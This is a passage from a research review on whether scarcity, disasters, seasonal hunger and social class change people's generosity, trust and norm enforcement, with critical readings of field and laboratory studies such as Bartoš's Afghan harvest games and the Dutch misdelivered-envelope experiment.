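For *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, Castillo and Hernandez (2025) interviewed the same farming households in Guatemala's Western Highlands in late 2019 and then once a year from 2020 to 2022. Poverty rates in the region are up to 81%, and the government's pandemic restrictions were among the strictest in Central America. Nearly all the households lived in communities that also closed their own borders, some for about a year.

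The heads of 1,262 households took part in all four rounds. They became more willing to take risks when the pandemic began, but this had worn off by 2022. Their trust in other people and their view of other people's generosity fell and stayed low throughout. Early in the pandemic, these declines were larger in places with more COVID-19 cases. Two tropical storms hit the area in late 2020, and 43% of the households reported severe effects, mainly lost crops. The answers from these households changed no more than those from households that had escaped the storms.

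This is the longest of the before-and-after studies, but its questions do not support the apparent finding that hardship can reduce social preferences for years. The generosity question asked whether people would try to help the respondent or were always worrying about their own problems, so it measured what farmers expected from others rather than what they would give. A farmer whose neighbours have blocked the road into the village, and who has hardly met anyone from outside it in a year, may well expect less help while being as ready to offer it as before.

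The interview method also changed, from visits in November and December 2019 to phone calls in May and June for the later rounds, so the baseline differs from those rounds in both setting and season. Of the original 2,142 households, 880 dropped out. Those who stayed resembled the full sample in most respects, which makes bias from dropout less likely, but they may still have differed in how much they trusted others.

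#### Drought

Drought resembles the slow shortages of a famine more than a cyclone does. *Drought exposure decreases altruism with salient group identities as key moderator* reports survey experiments with refugees from Syria and Iraq. Those who had experienced drought were less altruistic overall, and the difference was much larger when the researchers described the person in need as a member of a hostile ethnic or religious group. These refugees had also lived through war and flight, and drought may have hit areas where relations between groups were already worse. But the results fit the parochialism that Vardy and Atkinson found in Vanuatu, and suggest that long shortages are most likely to reduce help for people on the other side of an existing conflict.

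### Whether stated values move

In *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024) conclude that recessions, wars and other shocks to a whole society change many preferences and beliefs, including political views, attitudes to risk and trust in institutions. The effects are stronger and last longer in young adults. The evidence they review counts against the assumption in standard economic models that circumstances change people's choices but not their underlying preferences.

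Psychologists disagree about why youth matters. In one theory, people form their basic values between about 18 and 25 and change little afterwards. In another, they gradually become less open to change as they age, and in a third, they remain open all their lives. Economists have suggested that youth could matter without a special formative period if people learn mainly from their own experience. A year of recession is a twentieth of a 20-year-old's life but a sixtieth of a 60-year-old's, so the younger person would learn more from it.

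Learning of this kind changes beliefs, but it may look like a change of values in a survey. Suppose a man starts to support higher unemployment benefits after a recession. He may have come to care more about poor people, or he may have discovered that hard-working people lose their jobs too. Giuliano and Spilimbergo write that most survey questions do not distinguish between preferences and beliefs, and that researchers often interpret similar findings in different ways.

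The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed the best-known theory of scarcity and stated values in *The Silent Revolution* (1977). His scarcity hypothesis holds that people prioritize whatever is in short supply. Poor and insecure people therefore put income and order first, and people who can take these for granted care more about free expression and a say in decisions. He added that people's priorities largely reflect the conditions they grew up in, so when a society grows rich, its priorities change slowly as younger generations replace older ones.

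Inglehart's usual test asked people to choose among four goals for their country: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. A ranking like this cannot separate a change in values from a change in marginal utility, the principle Inglehart himself compared his hypothesis to. A woman who puts rising prices first in a year when bread has doubled in price may value free speech as much as before but find inflation more urgent. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that the list was also flawed because it mentioned prices but not jobs. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main worry in the early 1980s, people who were anxious about work had to pick something else, and many then looked less materialist.

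The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a broader set of ten basic values, including security, achievement, benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). His questionnaires cover the principles that guide a person's life, which should make the answers less sensitive to current prices. Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly have generally found fairly stable priorities, with modest shifts after major upheavals. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2022) followed Australian adults into the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants came to value security and conformity more and novelty and independence less, and by late 2020 their concern for others had declined somewhat.

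Economic trouble has not always made people value benevolence less. Sortheix, Parker and colleagues (2019) compared successive samples of young Europeans before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Security and tradition gained importance, but so did benevolence. Stated values therefore shift under pressure, most reliably towards safety. The evidence that people also come to care less about each other is much weaker.

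### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement concerns who people think is in danger. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, propose that people help their group when they see it as threatened, but help themselves when they feel personally threatened. This would explain the two opposite effects of Cyclone Pam. It also fits a finding that charitable giving generally rises after mass shootings in the United States but falls in the places where they happened.

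Weisel and Zultan tested the idea with a game between two teams of three. Players could keep their money or contribute it, and each contribution helped their teammates and hurt the rival team. When the instructions presented this as a contest between the teams' totals, conflict increased cooperation, mainly among people who were already prosocial. Their contribution rate was 55%, compared with 33% in a version without a rival team. When the instructions instead explained how each rival's contribution would reduce the player's own earnings, conflict cut cooperation from 61% to 31%, even though the payoffs were the same. Changing how people understood the threat was therefore enough to reverse its effect, without making anyone poorer.

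The theory fits the war studies less well, because victims of violence had good reason to feel personally threatened and still became more generous to their own groups. However, Bauer and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that measured personal exposure than in those that measured the community's exposure. Most of the games also took place years after the fighting, when the personal danger had passed.

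Severity is another possible explanation. Sawada and colleagues cite earlier research claiming that small shocks make people more prosocial and large ones make them less so, and Weisel and Zultan describe a similar pattern in companies' charitable giving. Large disasters also cause more personal loss, so severity and personal loss may be the same explanation. At least one study is a clear exception. *The Effect of Emotion on Prosocial Tendency*, a paper on COVID-19, cites a study of China's Wenchuan earthquake in which prosocial behaviour increased with the destruction of homes and stayed higher for at least a year.

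Timing explains some of the conflict. The two global surveys suggest that natural disasters reduce prosociality at first and that the effect later fades or reverses, which fits the increase that Cassar and colleagues found in Thailand years after the tsunami. But sociologists in the field have described nearly the opposite, with a surge of help in the first days and a decline over the following months. They counted what people did when their neighbours needed digging out, whereas a survey asks people how generous they are in general, perhaps months later, when they are tired and still waiting for insurance money. The same person could easily have helped more than usual in the first week and reported being less generous than usual in the sixth month.

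Migration can also make a disaster seem to have changed people's generosity when nobody has changed. Suppose half of a village's 100 people give away four coins in a game and the other half give two, for an average of three. A flood then drives out 25 of the less generous half. The average rises to 3.3, although everyone who stayed gives exactly what they gave before. If the more generous people leave instead, perhaps because they have more friends to stay with, the flood will seem to have made the village less generous. This was largely not a problem for Sawada and colleagues in Iwanuma, where almost nobody had moved away, but it often is for studies that recruit whoever is living in a damaged area years later.

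Finally, trust is mostly a belief about what other people will do, though many studies treat it as a value. Standard survey questions may not measure that belief well. *Demystifying trust* compared answers to the usual survey question with behaviour in a public goods game among high school students in rural Thailand and Cambodia. The answers did not help predict how much students contributed, but students' expectations about the game strongly influenced their contributions.

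The distinction matters most after a civil war. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought each other in the 1990s, Cassar, Grosjean and Whitt paired people at random with someone from their own village. According to Bauer and colleagues, those who had experienced violence sent less money in the trust game, especially where opposing sides lived close together. But they were more active in local associations, where they could choose whom they dealt with.

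## Field experiments on seasonal scarcity, poverty and sharing

Farmers who live off one main harvest grow poorer and then richer every year, at predictable times. Researchers can therefore test the same people in both conditions without having to guess where a disaster will strike.

### Afghan farmers before and after the harvest

Bartoš ran the most informative of these studies in ten villages in the highlands of Balkh province, in northern Afghanistan. In April 2013, during the lean season, 291 farmers played his games, and 207 of them played again in October, after the harvest. Most of the other 84 had left to find work. All the players were men because local custom kept women from taking part.

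The farmers were much worse off in April than in October. Of those asked, 86% were in debt, compared with 70% in October, and household heads had earned about a third less cash in the previous month. The men had also been unable to work for almost eight days of that month, compared with about two in October, and they reported more stress.

Bartoš put the men in anonymous groups of three from the same village. They played the dictator game with ten units of money, and the third-party punishment game, in which the third man had five units of his own. He could pay one unit to take three from the dictator, or two units to take six. None of this money went to the recipient. One unit was about 13% of a casual labourer's daily wage.

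The third man decided in advance how he would respond to every possible gift, from nothing to all ten units. Bartoš used these answers to find the lowest gift each man would leave unpunished, which measures how strictly the man enforced sharing.

| Measure | Lean season | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift in the dictator game, out of 10 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Average gift when a third man could punish | 2.87 | 3.10 |
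| Lowest gift that third men left unpunished, on average | 1.35 | 3.03 |
| Third men who punished a gift of nothing | 62% | 94% |

The differences in punishment are unlikely to be due to chance, though the small differences in gifts could easily be. Bartoš simulated many random pairings of dictators and third parties, and found that about 18% of dictators would have lost money through punishment in the lean season and 40% after the harvest.

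Individual dictators were fairly consistent too. In the plain dictator game, almost 65% gave within one unit of what they had given six months earlier. When Bartoš shuffled the choices at random, the figure was 42.5%. Only 22 of the 68 dictators could remember what they had given in April, so few could have been trying to look consistent.

Every returning player had played in the lean season first, so experience may have made them stricter. To check this, Bartoš recruited 204 new players in October, and they were about as strict as the returning ones. But after adjustment for age, schooling, household size and village, the new dictators gave about 0.7 of a unit more in the plain game than the returning ones. The new players were younger and less often heads of households, which might explain the difference. The finding that sharing stayed the same is still slightly less secure than the finding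 that punishment fell.

#### Norms or preferences

Bartoš thinks the villages' norms had changed, not each man's own willingness to punish. Men whose income had not fallen in the lean season lowered their standard by 1.78 units on average, and men whose income had fallen lowered it by 1.05. If men punished less because of their own hunger, the effect should have been largest among those who had become poorer. Age, schooling, household size and personal poverty did not predict the change.

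Enforcement weakened more in villages where poverty had worsened more, and differences in poverty accounted for about a third of the variation between villages. Players also expected less enforcement in the lean season, when 65% of the men in the third-party role thought that most others would punish a gift of nothing, compared with 79% after the harvest.

Bartoš calls this evidence suggestive, and it has gaps. The study covered only ten villages, and only 52 of the third men gave consistent answers in both seasons, too few to rule out a moderate effect of personal hardship. He also inferred the norm from what people did, without asking them what a man ought to give.

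A change in beliefs about who is in need could also explain the village pattern. In a badly hit village, a third man has good reason to suspect that a dictator who keeps all the money needs it for food. If he has always believed that people should share only when they can afford to, he is applying the same norm to a poorer neighbour.

A higher marginal utility of money might explain both stable sharing and weaker punishment, although Bartoš argues that it could not easily do so. When money is scarce, giving is a greater sacrifice for the dictator but also helps the recipient more, and these effects could cancel out. Punishment takes money from both the punisher and the dictator and gives it to no one. Someone whose concern for others never changed could therefore share as much as before and punish less. The punisher's own loss is probably not the main reason, since men who had not become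 poorer were also more lenient, but the greater harm to a hungry dictator could be. Stable sharing doesn't prove that values are stable either, because sharing also depends on how much both people need the money.

Outside the games, cooperation did decline in the lean season. In the past month, 51% of the men had taken part in a voluntary activity, compared with 65% after the harvest. They were also less likely to be lending money and more likely to have been in a dispute. But the men were ill more often and had less to lend, so the decline does not necessarily mean they cared less about each other.

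Whether weaker enforcement does harm depends partly on how long it lasts. Bartoš cites cases collected by the political economist Elinor Ostrom in which communities reduced fines for taking too much water during shortages and cooperation survived. He also cites laboratory games in which cooperation gradually declines when nobody can punish. In his own games, dictators gave no more when a third man could punish them, and about 70% expected to escape punishment in either season. Fear of punishment therefore seems to have had little effect on their giving, at least in one-off games six months apart.

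### Herders on poor land in Namibia

The Afghan farmers could expect relief within months, but some of the Namibian herders whom Prediger and colleagues studied lived in an area where pasture had been poor for decades. In the joy-of-destruction game, 40% of the herders from that area paid to destroy some of their partner's money, compared with 23% from an area with better pasture.

Fear of the partner explains much of the destruction in both areas, but not the difference between them. Of the herders who expected to lose money, 81% destroyed some of their partner's. The published percentages imply that 15 of the 60 players in the poor area and 16 of the 60 in the better area expected this, so suspicion was about equally common. Among players who did not expect to lose money, 22% (ten people) destroyed some of their partner's in the poor area and 7% (three people) in the better one. These numbers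 are small, but they suggest that some herders in the poor area were readier to harm a partner they did not fear.

The same herders also played a public goods game, in which those in the poor area cooperated just as well as those in the better area. They contributed 4.73 of their 10 Namibian dollars on average, compared with 4.45 in the better area. People who destroyed money tended to contribute more, which is hard to explain with a single weight on other people's payoffs. Prediger and colleagues suggest that the herders cooperated when everyone could gain, but turned spiteful when there was nothing to gain and they might fall behind. Herders in the top third of their group by herd size were less likely to destroy money, which fits this explanation.

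The researchers also had to show that the land had affected the people, and not the other way round. They attribute the difference in pasture mainly to soil. Traditional authorities control who may settle where, and there had been no migration in any of the places studied over the previous ten years, so it is unlikely that spiteful people had ended up on the worse land. But the study compared only two areas, which may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. It also tested each person only once, so it cannot show whether the herders on poor land would behave differently after several good years. The study also cannot distinguish a change in norms from a change in values.

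### Trust in Tanzania

For *The Material Basis of Cooperation* (2023), Agneman, Falco and colleagues studied seasonal hunger, this time in the Singida region of central Tanzania. They visited villages in early May 2020, just before the harvest, and again in mid-July. The share of households that reported having gone without enough food at some point in the past month fell from seven in ten in May to three in ten in July.

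Participants played a trust game that the researchers presented as an investment in seed. The first player received 4,000 shillings, about a day's minimum wage in farming, and could invest all, half or none of it. The researchers tripled the investment, and a second, anonymous player divided the proceeds.

Agneman and colleagues recorded 363 investment decisions by 310 people. The average investment was about 2,800 shillings before the harvest and 3,060 after it. Among the 53 people who played in both seasons, the average was 583 shillings, or nearly a fifth, lower before the harvest. The seasonal difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how often each household had gone short of food. In an analysis using satellite images, trust also rose more after the harvest in areas that depended more on crops.

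Agneman and colleagues also used the harvest to estimate the effect of food itself on trust. This method treats the harvest as an outside event that affects trust only by changing how much people have to eat. They checked for other influences, including festivities and the spread of COVID-19, but a harvest also brings in cash and may relieve worry, and it is hard to separate these effects from the effect of food.

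Agneman and colleagues suggest that losing 2,000 shillings hurts much more when a family is close to going hungry, so people near that point avoid a risky investment even if they expect it to pay off on average. If so, scarcity changed people's constraints without reducing their goodwill. The researchers chose this game because the investor can profit, and they note that altruism is not the main influence on how people play it. The result therefore does not conflict with the stable gifts in Afghanistan. Players giving money in the Afghan dictator game knew exactly what they would lose, while the Tanzanian investors had to rely on a stranger.

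### Favouring one's own group

Two other harvest studies looked at whether scarcity makes people favour their own group. Boonmanunt and Meier paired rice farmers in Thailand with partners from the same village or a different one, testing some farmers before the harvest and others after it. Farmers favoured their own village in cooperation and norm enforcement only after the harvest, when they had more money. Aksoy and Palma tested coffee farmers in Guatemala in both a lean and a plentiful period. The farmers cheated for their own gain about as much in both periods, but favoured their own group only in the plentiful one.

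These results go against the common idea that hardship makes people favour their own group. They also differ from studies that found greater parochialism after wars and after Cyclone Pam. One possible reason is that favouring a neighbour takes money or effort, which people have less of before the harvest. Another is that loyalty to one's village is a norm, and people enforce it less during scarcity, as they do other norms. The Thai result on norm enforcement fits the second explanation, since the Afghan players also came from the same village and enforced sharing less when food was short. In a related experiment that Bartoš cites, Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier found that when money was scarce, people responded less to reminders of what they ought to do.

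Evidence from Tanzania weakly suggests the opposite. Agneman and colleagues randomly told some investors that their partner lived in their own village and others that the partner came from another part of the country. Food scarcity seemed to reduce trust more when the partner was an outsider. Investors who cannot afford a loss may simply see a stranger from far away as a riskier partner. Bartoš could not compare insiders with outsiders, because all his players shared with men from their own village. He cites the Thai and Guatemalan studies as further evidence that sharing itself stays stable under scarcity.

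### The misdelivered envelopes

Harvest studies follow the same people as their circumstances change. Much more research compares rich people with poor people, who also differ in education, health, work and much else, so it is harder to separate values from circumstances. In 2010 and 2012, the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues reported that people of higher social class gave less, cheated more and broke traffic laws more often. But a driver who speeds past a pedestrian crossing may be selfish or may find the fine easy to pay.

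Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop designed the test in *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (2017) so that helping required the same small effort from everyone. In late 2013 they chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Dressed as postal workers, the researchers put an envelope addressed to somebody else into each letterbox. Anyone could see through the paper that it held a card from a grandfather to his grandson, Joost, and a gift of €5 or €20.

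Half of the envelopes contained a banknote. The others contained a bank transfer card that only Joost could use, so the household gained nothing by keeping it. To return the envelope, people only had to drop it into a public postbox. The households did not know they were part of an experiment, so they had no reason to impress the researchers.

| Contents | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
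|---|---|---|
| €5 transfer card | 87% | 51% |
| €20 transfer card | 84% | 44% |
| €5 note | 82% | 33% |
| €20 note | 71% | 22% |
| All envelopes | 81% | 38% |

The poor households' need for money could explain why they kept more of the banknotes, but not why they returned so few of the transfer cards. Andreoni and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the low return rate. They posted 85 similar envelopes themselves, and all reached Joost, though one was missing its banknote. They surveyed 45 social housing tenants, who checked their letterboxes six times a week on average, and 89% knew how to return a stray letter. In an extra test with 45 poor households, the card said Joost was struggling to pay his bills. The return rate was 53%, only slightly higher than for the other transfer cards.

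A further test suggests that posting a letter was harder for poor households. The researchers sent people a stamped envelope and promised them €20 for posting it back within a month. Only 60% of poor households did, compared with 69% of rich ones. Some people were probably too worried, busy or disorganised to post it, so it would be a mistake to treat posting as a measure of concern and conclude that two-fifths of the poor households did not care about their own income. The poor households that returned Joost's envelopes also took longer to do so, about 13 days on average compared with about eight for rich ones.

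### From return rates to altruism

Poor households returned the most transfer cards in the week when wages and benefits arrived, and fewer in each week after that. Rich households showed no such decline. Andreoni and colleagues took this as a sign that financial pressure builds between paydays and makes small favours a lower priority for families. They built a model to estimate how altruistic each group would be without that pressure.

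In the model, a household has some level of altruism, *a*, by which the researchers mean any inclination to return the envelope. Financial pressure works against it. The pressure is *p* in the payday week, 2*p* a week later, then 3*p* and 4*p*. If *w* is the number of weeks since the payday week, a household returns a transfer card when

*a* − *p*(*w* + 1) > 0.

With a banknote, the household also gains *n* by keeping it, which stands for the usefulness of the money minus any guilt. It returns the note when

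*a* − *n* − *p*(*w* + 1) > 0,

where *p* may have a different value from the one for transfer cards.

Households also differ in ways nobody can observe, so the researchers used a probit regression, which turns the score on the left-hand side of each formula into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of return, and 0.85 means about 80%.

For transfer cards, the poor households' score was 0.403 in the payday week and fell by 0.447 each week, so their predicted return rate drops from about 66% in that first week to 17% in the fourth. The rich households' score started at 0.919 and rose by 0.144 each week, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Even in the payday week, the rich were clearly more likely to return a card, at about 82%.

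To estimate altruism from these scores, the researchers added back the pressure that households already felt in the payday week, which by their formula equals one week's increase in pressure. This gives poor households an altruism score of 0.403 + 0.447 = 0.850. The estimated pressure on rich households is negative, so adding it back lowers their score to about 0.78. The adjusted scores are close, and the researchers concluded that the two groups' social preferences did not differ.

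This near-equality depends on extending the straight line back by one week, to an imaginary week with no pressure at all. Different assumptions about the payday week give very different answers from the same regression:

| Pressure already present in the payday week | Altruism of poor households | Altruism of rich households |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| One week's increase, as the researchers assumed | 0.85 | 0.78 |
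| Two weeks' increase | 1.30 | 0.63 |

The rich care more under the first assumption, and the poor care more under the third. Andreoni and colleagues write that the straight line is not critical, because they reached the same conclusions when they estimated each week separately. But separate estimates cannot solve this problem, because comparing the four weeks cannot reveal pressure that was present in all of them. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure any such extra pressure, but argue that leaving it out is cautious, because poor families probably feel more of it and the model would then underestimate their altruism. That is reasonable, but pressure could also fall almost to nothing just after payday, and the model would then overestimate their altruism.

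The estimate of financial pressure on the rich is also negative, which would mean that they became more helpful as payday receded. This is probably noise. If rich households felt no financial pressure in any week, their altruism would be 1.06, and the gap between the groups would partly return.

Even if the assumptions are right, the estimates are very imprecise. The standard error of the difference in altruism is 0.38, five times the difference. The model predicts that without pressure the rich would return 78% of transfer cards and the poor 80%. If the figure for the rich is correct, the data are compatible with a return rate for the poor of anywhere from about 54% to 94%. Only ten poor households received a transfer card in the last week before payday, when the pressure should have been greatest.

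The banknote results are also ambiguous. The estimated gain from keeping a banknote was 1.46 for the poor and close to zero for the rich. This could mean that poor households needed the money more, felt less guilty about keeping it, or both. Andreoni and colleagues prefer the first explanation because the two groups seemed equally altruistic, but that finding relies on the payday assumption. A value learner's conclusions depend on its assumptions in the same way.

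### The published version

In the journal version, *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment* (2021), Andreoni and colleagues replaced the model of altruism and pressure with a simpler regression that estimates how many percentage points each factor adds to the chance of return. They also dropped the claim that rich and poor have the same social preferences.

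Overall, rich households were 43 percentage points more likely than poor households to return an envelope. In a regression that adjusted for the banknotes, the time since payday and the distance to a postbox and to Joost's house, they were still 31 points more likely to return a transfer card in the payday week. The earlier model had implied a gap of about 16 points for that week. The estimates differ partly because the new regression fitted a single weekly decline to both kinds of envelope, although in poor households only the return rate for transfer cards had declined.

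Andreoni and colleagues now write that they cannot identify what causes the remaining gap, which could reflect wealth, education or social status. The 2017 version suggests that education may matter, but it had schooling data for only about a third of the households. Among the most educated of these, the poor returned 86% of the envelopes and the rich 88%, while among the least educated, the poor returned 42% and the rich 77%. However, there were only 14 highly educated poor households, and the missing data may not be random.

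The published conclusion is much better supported than the original one. In the experiment, rich people in one Dutch city were more likely than poor people to do a small favour for a stranger, which provides no support for the idea that wealth makes people selfish. But the experiment does not show that the poor would behave like the rich if they had more money.

### Social class and helping in general

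The gap between rich and poor households was unusually large in the envelope experiment. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Social class and prosociality*, combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies and found that people of higher social class were slightly more prosocial. The correlation was 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that class accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in prosociality. The correlation in the envelope experiment was about 0.44, but this figure is exaggerated because the experiment compared only very rich and very poor households.

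Wu and colleagues tested whether poor people help more, because they rely on each other to manage risks, or less, because helping takes a larger share of what they have and they feel more deprived. The small positive correlation between social class and helping favours the second theory, as does the fact that the correlation is stronger for actual behaviour (0.079) than for stated intentions (0.039).

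The link was also stronger when other people could see the help (0.065) than when they could not (0.016). Part of the difference between classes may therefore come from concern for reputation, or from richer people having more opportunities to be generous in public. The envelope results do not fit this pattern, since the gap was still very large even though nobody could see whether a household returned an envelope.

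Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke argued in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026) that both theories could be right in different situations. They reanalysed 245 of the studies, keeping only those that measured actual helping and objective signs of class such as income or education. When people helped without meeting the person in need, the correlation with class was 0.12 if helping cost money and 0.08 if it did not. When they dealt with the person directly, the correlation was 0.02 in both cases.

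We would expect the difference between 0.12 and 0.08 if poor people are held back by what they can afford. Stark and colleagues suggest that the figures for direct contact are low because working-class people tend to see themselves as more connected to others and so feel more obliged to help someone in front of them. That would be closer to a difference in values. But class made almost no difference to helping in person, and the reanalysis did not measure how connected anyone felt.

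The researchers looked for more direct evidence in a German survey of 8,525 people. Lower-class respondents were less likely to say that the course of their lives depended on themselves, and people who doubted that it did spent slightly more time caring for someone in need. The researchers treat this doubt as a sign of connection to others, but it could just as well reflect an insecure job or poor health. A family that cannot afford a paid carer may also spend more hours looking after a sick parent without feeling closer to other people than a richer family does.

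## Laboratory experiments on scarcity, stress and hunger

Studies of social class compare people who differ in much besides money, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to experience scarcity. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything else, including how much they cared about other people when they arrived. A difference in behaviour too large to be chance must then come from the treatment.

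Random assignment lets researchers tell that a shortage changed what people did, but not why. A student who shares less after missing breakfast may care less about the recipient, or may just want the money for food. The shortages are also mild. Researchers can't take away people's savings, so they have students skip a meal, run low on tokens in a computer task or give a speech to unfriendly judges, and the students know it will be over in a few hours. Experiments this short can't show what people do after months of debt or hunger, when their savings have gone and their neighbours' norms have changed.

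### The scarcity mindset

Much of this research tests a theory from *Scarcity* (2013), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. They argued that a shortage of money, time, company or anything else narrows attention and adds worry. The narrower focus helps people stretch the little they have, but the worry leaves less capacity for reasoning, memory and self-control. A man who needs 50 dollars by Friday may therefore take an expensive loan without thinking about how he will repay it. On this account, scarcity reduces his capacity to think without changing his values.

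The best-known evidence came from Indian sugarcane farmers, who did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control before the harvest than after. The difference was about as large as the effect of losing a night's sleep. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban et al., 2025) describes mixed results since then. Researchers found similar effects in Zambia and Uganda but not in Brazil, and American workers did no better after payday than before. Indian workers who received almost a month's wages early made fewer attention errors than those still waiting. Cash grants in Liberia, the United States and Canada did not consistently improve performance.

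Szecsi and colleagues combined 26 estimates from 14 studies with 30,341 participants. On average, having more money improved performance by only 0.06 standard deviations. They also calculated Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The overall Bayes factor was 1.35, which is close to no evidence either way. The Bayes factor was 8.08 for cash grants, which supports an effect, and 0.18 for payday studies, which counts against one, though both results varied with the method of analysis. A 2024 meta-analysis by de Almeida and colleagues found a much larger gap, of 0.29 to 0.58, but relied mainly on correlations, and education accounted for about 60% of the gap.

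Scarcity therefore probably reduces mental capacity much less than the sugarcane study suggested. If so, this reduction is a poor explanation for large changes in how people treat each other.

### Regaining what is missing

Civai and colleagues built their framework on the same theory but argue that scarcity can push social behaviour in either direction. Because people focus on what they lack, they should cooperate more when cooperating would help them regain it, and less when acting selfishly would. Lasting conditions, such as a person's empathy or the strictness of local norms, can strengthen or weaken the effect. Scarcity can also affect behaviour by changing passing emotions. In one case they cite, people who believed that a vaccine was scarce became less willing to get it, probably because they thought others needed it more. An observer might have taken their reluctance for distrust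 of the vaccine.

The framework's main prediction requires no change in values. A farmer who helps the neighbours dig a well in a drought, and ignores them in a wet year, may care about them equally in both. But the framework includes so many conditions that it can explain almost any result after the fact. For example, most studies suggest that scarcity increases parochialism, but the harvest studies in Thailand and Guatemala found the opposite. Civai and colleagues suggest that this is because farmers in different villages face the same hardships and expect to return each other's favours. This explanation is plausible, but it still needs testing on new cases.

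In *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, Civai, Caserotti and colleagues (2022) questioned 900 British adults in May and August 2020. This was a survey, not a randomised experiment. Participants imagined that they and 49 other residents each had ten eight-hour slots to spend outdoors. Each slot that a resident gave up would end the lockdown 16 hours earlier for everyone, so it would last 365 days if nobody gave up any slots and 31 days if everyone gave up all ten. People who missed company cooperated more, and people who missed their freedom cooperated less. Material worries, such as paying bills, made no difference.

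Under the rules of the game, an earlier end to the lockdown would have restored both company and freedom, so it is hard to accept that cooperating would bring back only company. People who missed their freedom may have been unwilling to wait for it or doubted that the other residents would do their part. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody actually gave up time in the park.

In *How resource sharing resists scarcity*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2022) created a real but tiny shortage. They told 32 students in Shenzhen that they and a partner would each hear eight seconds of very unpleasant noise. Each student received 16, 8 or 4 seconds of relief and could pass some of it to the partner, who had none. Students gave away 49% of the relief when they had 16 seconds, and 43% when they had 8 or 4.

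With 16 seconds, a student could give half away and still avoid all the noise. With eight or four, each second given away meant another second of noise for the student. Yet the share students gave away fell by only six percentage points. Students who cared about their partner just as much throughout, but had less to spare, would produce this pattern. However, the sample was small, and the students knew that only one of their 90 choices would count.

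#### The influence of norms

*Scarcity and Cooperation* (2025) reports three experiments on whether scarcity affects how people respond to norms. Chinese students estimated the number of dots on a screen, and the program kept some of them at about one token and others at about ten. They needed at least one token at the end of each block to earn a bonus. Between rounds they played a public goods game in groups of four, in which each could keep 8 yuan or put all of it into a pot that the researchers doubled and shared out. The researchers arranged for most of the other players to contribute in one block and for few to do so in the other. In the first experiment, the 60 students contributed this often:

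| Other players who contributed | Students with about one token | Students with about ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 39% |
| 30% | 23% | 22% |

A player who contributed 8 yuan got back only 4 of it, whatever the others did, so self-interest doesn't explain the extra cooperation. Two more experiments, with 54 and 70 students, had similar results, including one about what players ought to do rather than what they usually did.

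If scarcity makes people follow a generous example more closely, their behaviour in a bad year depends heavily on whether the norm of sharing survives. The Afghan villagers Bartoš studied enforced sharing less in the lean season, so the norm could weaken just as people come to rely on it more. But the students with few tokens also reported more stress and less confidence than the others. They may have copied other players because they felt unsure of themselves, and a real food shortage might not have that effect.

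### Disasters in a game

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) tested whether the threat of a disaster increases cooperation. The researchers recruited 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines to play 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, players received 20 units and chose how many to pay into a group account. The researchers multiplied the payments by 1.6 and divided the account equally at the end.

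Some groups faced no danger. For others, a disaster could strike in any round, with a probability of 10% or 40% in the main versions. If it struck when the group had contributed less than 60 of its 80 units that round, every player lost everything earned so far. Groups that faced disasters contributed 27% more than the safe groups, and their contributions rose over time while those of the safe groups fell. Players in games of this kind usually match what others give, but here some gave a lot whatever the others did, and some gave little.

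Even a selfish player would have had good reason to keep contributing, so the players need not have cared more about each other. Suppose all four pay in 15 units a round, so that each earns 29 a round and has 145 after five rounds. A player who then pays in nothing gains 9 units but takes a 40% chance of losing everything.

Groups that had just suffered a disaster did not contribute more in the next round, but they did in later ones. The researchers suggest that players wrongly thought a second disaster was unlikely so soon after the first. Before any disaster struck, Swedish players contributed more under threat than in the safe version, while Filipino players did not clearly do so. This may be because people who live with typhoons are more used to taking such risks, but the two countries also differ in many other ways.

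In this game, enough cooperation always prevents the loss, so it resembles flood defence more than flood relief. Generosity can't prevent an earthquake, and the survivors have to decide afterwards whether to help someone who lost more than they did.

### Scarcity and cheating

For *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior*, Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2021) combined 44 studies with 6,921 participants to find out whether scarcity makes people more dishonest. Short-term scarcity did, but low social class did not:

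| Kind of scarcity | Increase in cheating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hunger or thirst | 0.39 |
| Reminders of scarcity | 0.32 |
| Lack of money | 0.24 |
| Low social class | 0.02 |

The average hungry or thirsty person cheated more than about 65% of the comparison group. In five experiments by Yam and colleagues, hungry or thirsty participants cheated more to get food or drink, but less to get things that would not relieve their hunger or thirst. Sharma and colleagues found that people who felt deprived of money cheated more and judged such cheating less harshly. The extra cheating disappeared when participants learned that it could not relieve the deprivation. Their milder judgement could be a real change in moral standards, or just an excuse.

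Some of the money experiments created scarcity by giving one participant less than another. Participants who receive less may cheat to correct an unfair division, and Gino and Pierce traced some of the cheating in their experiments to envy. These results may therefore reflect reactions to unfairness more than the effects of poverty.

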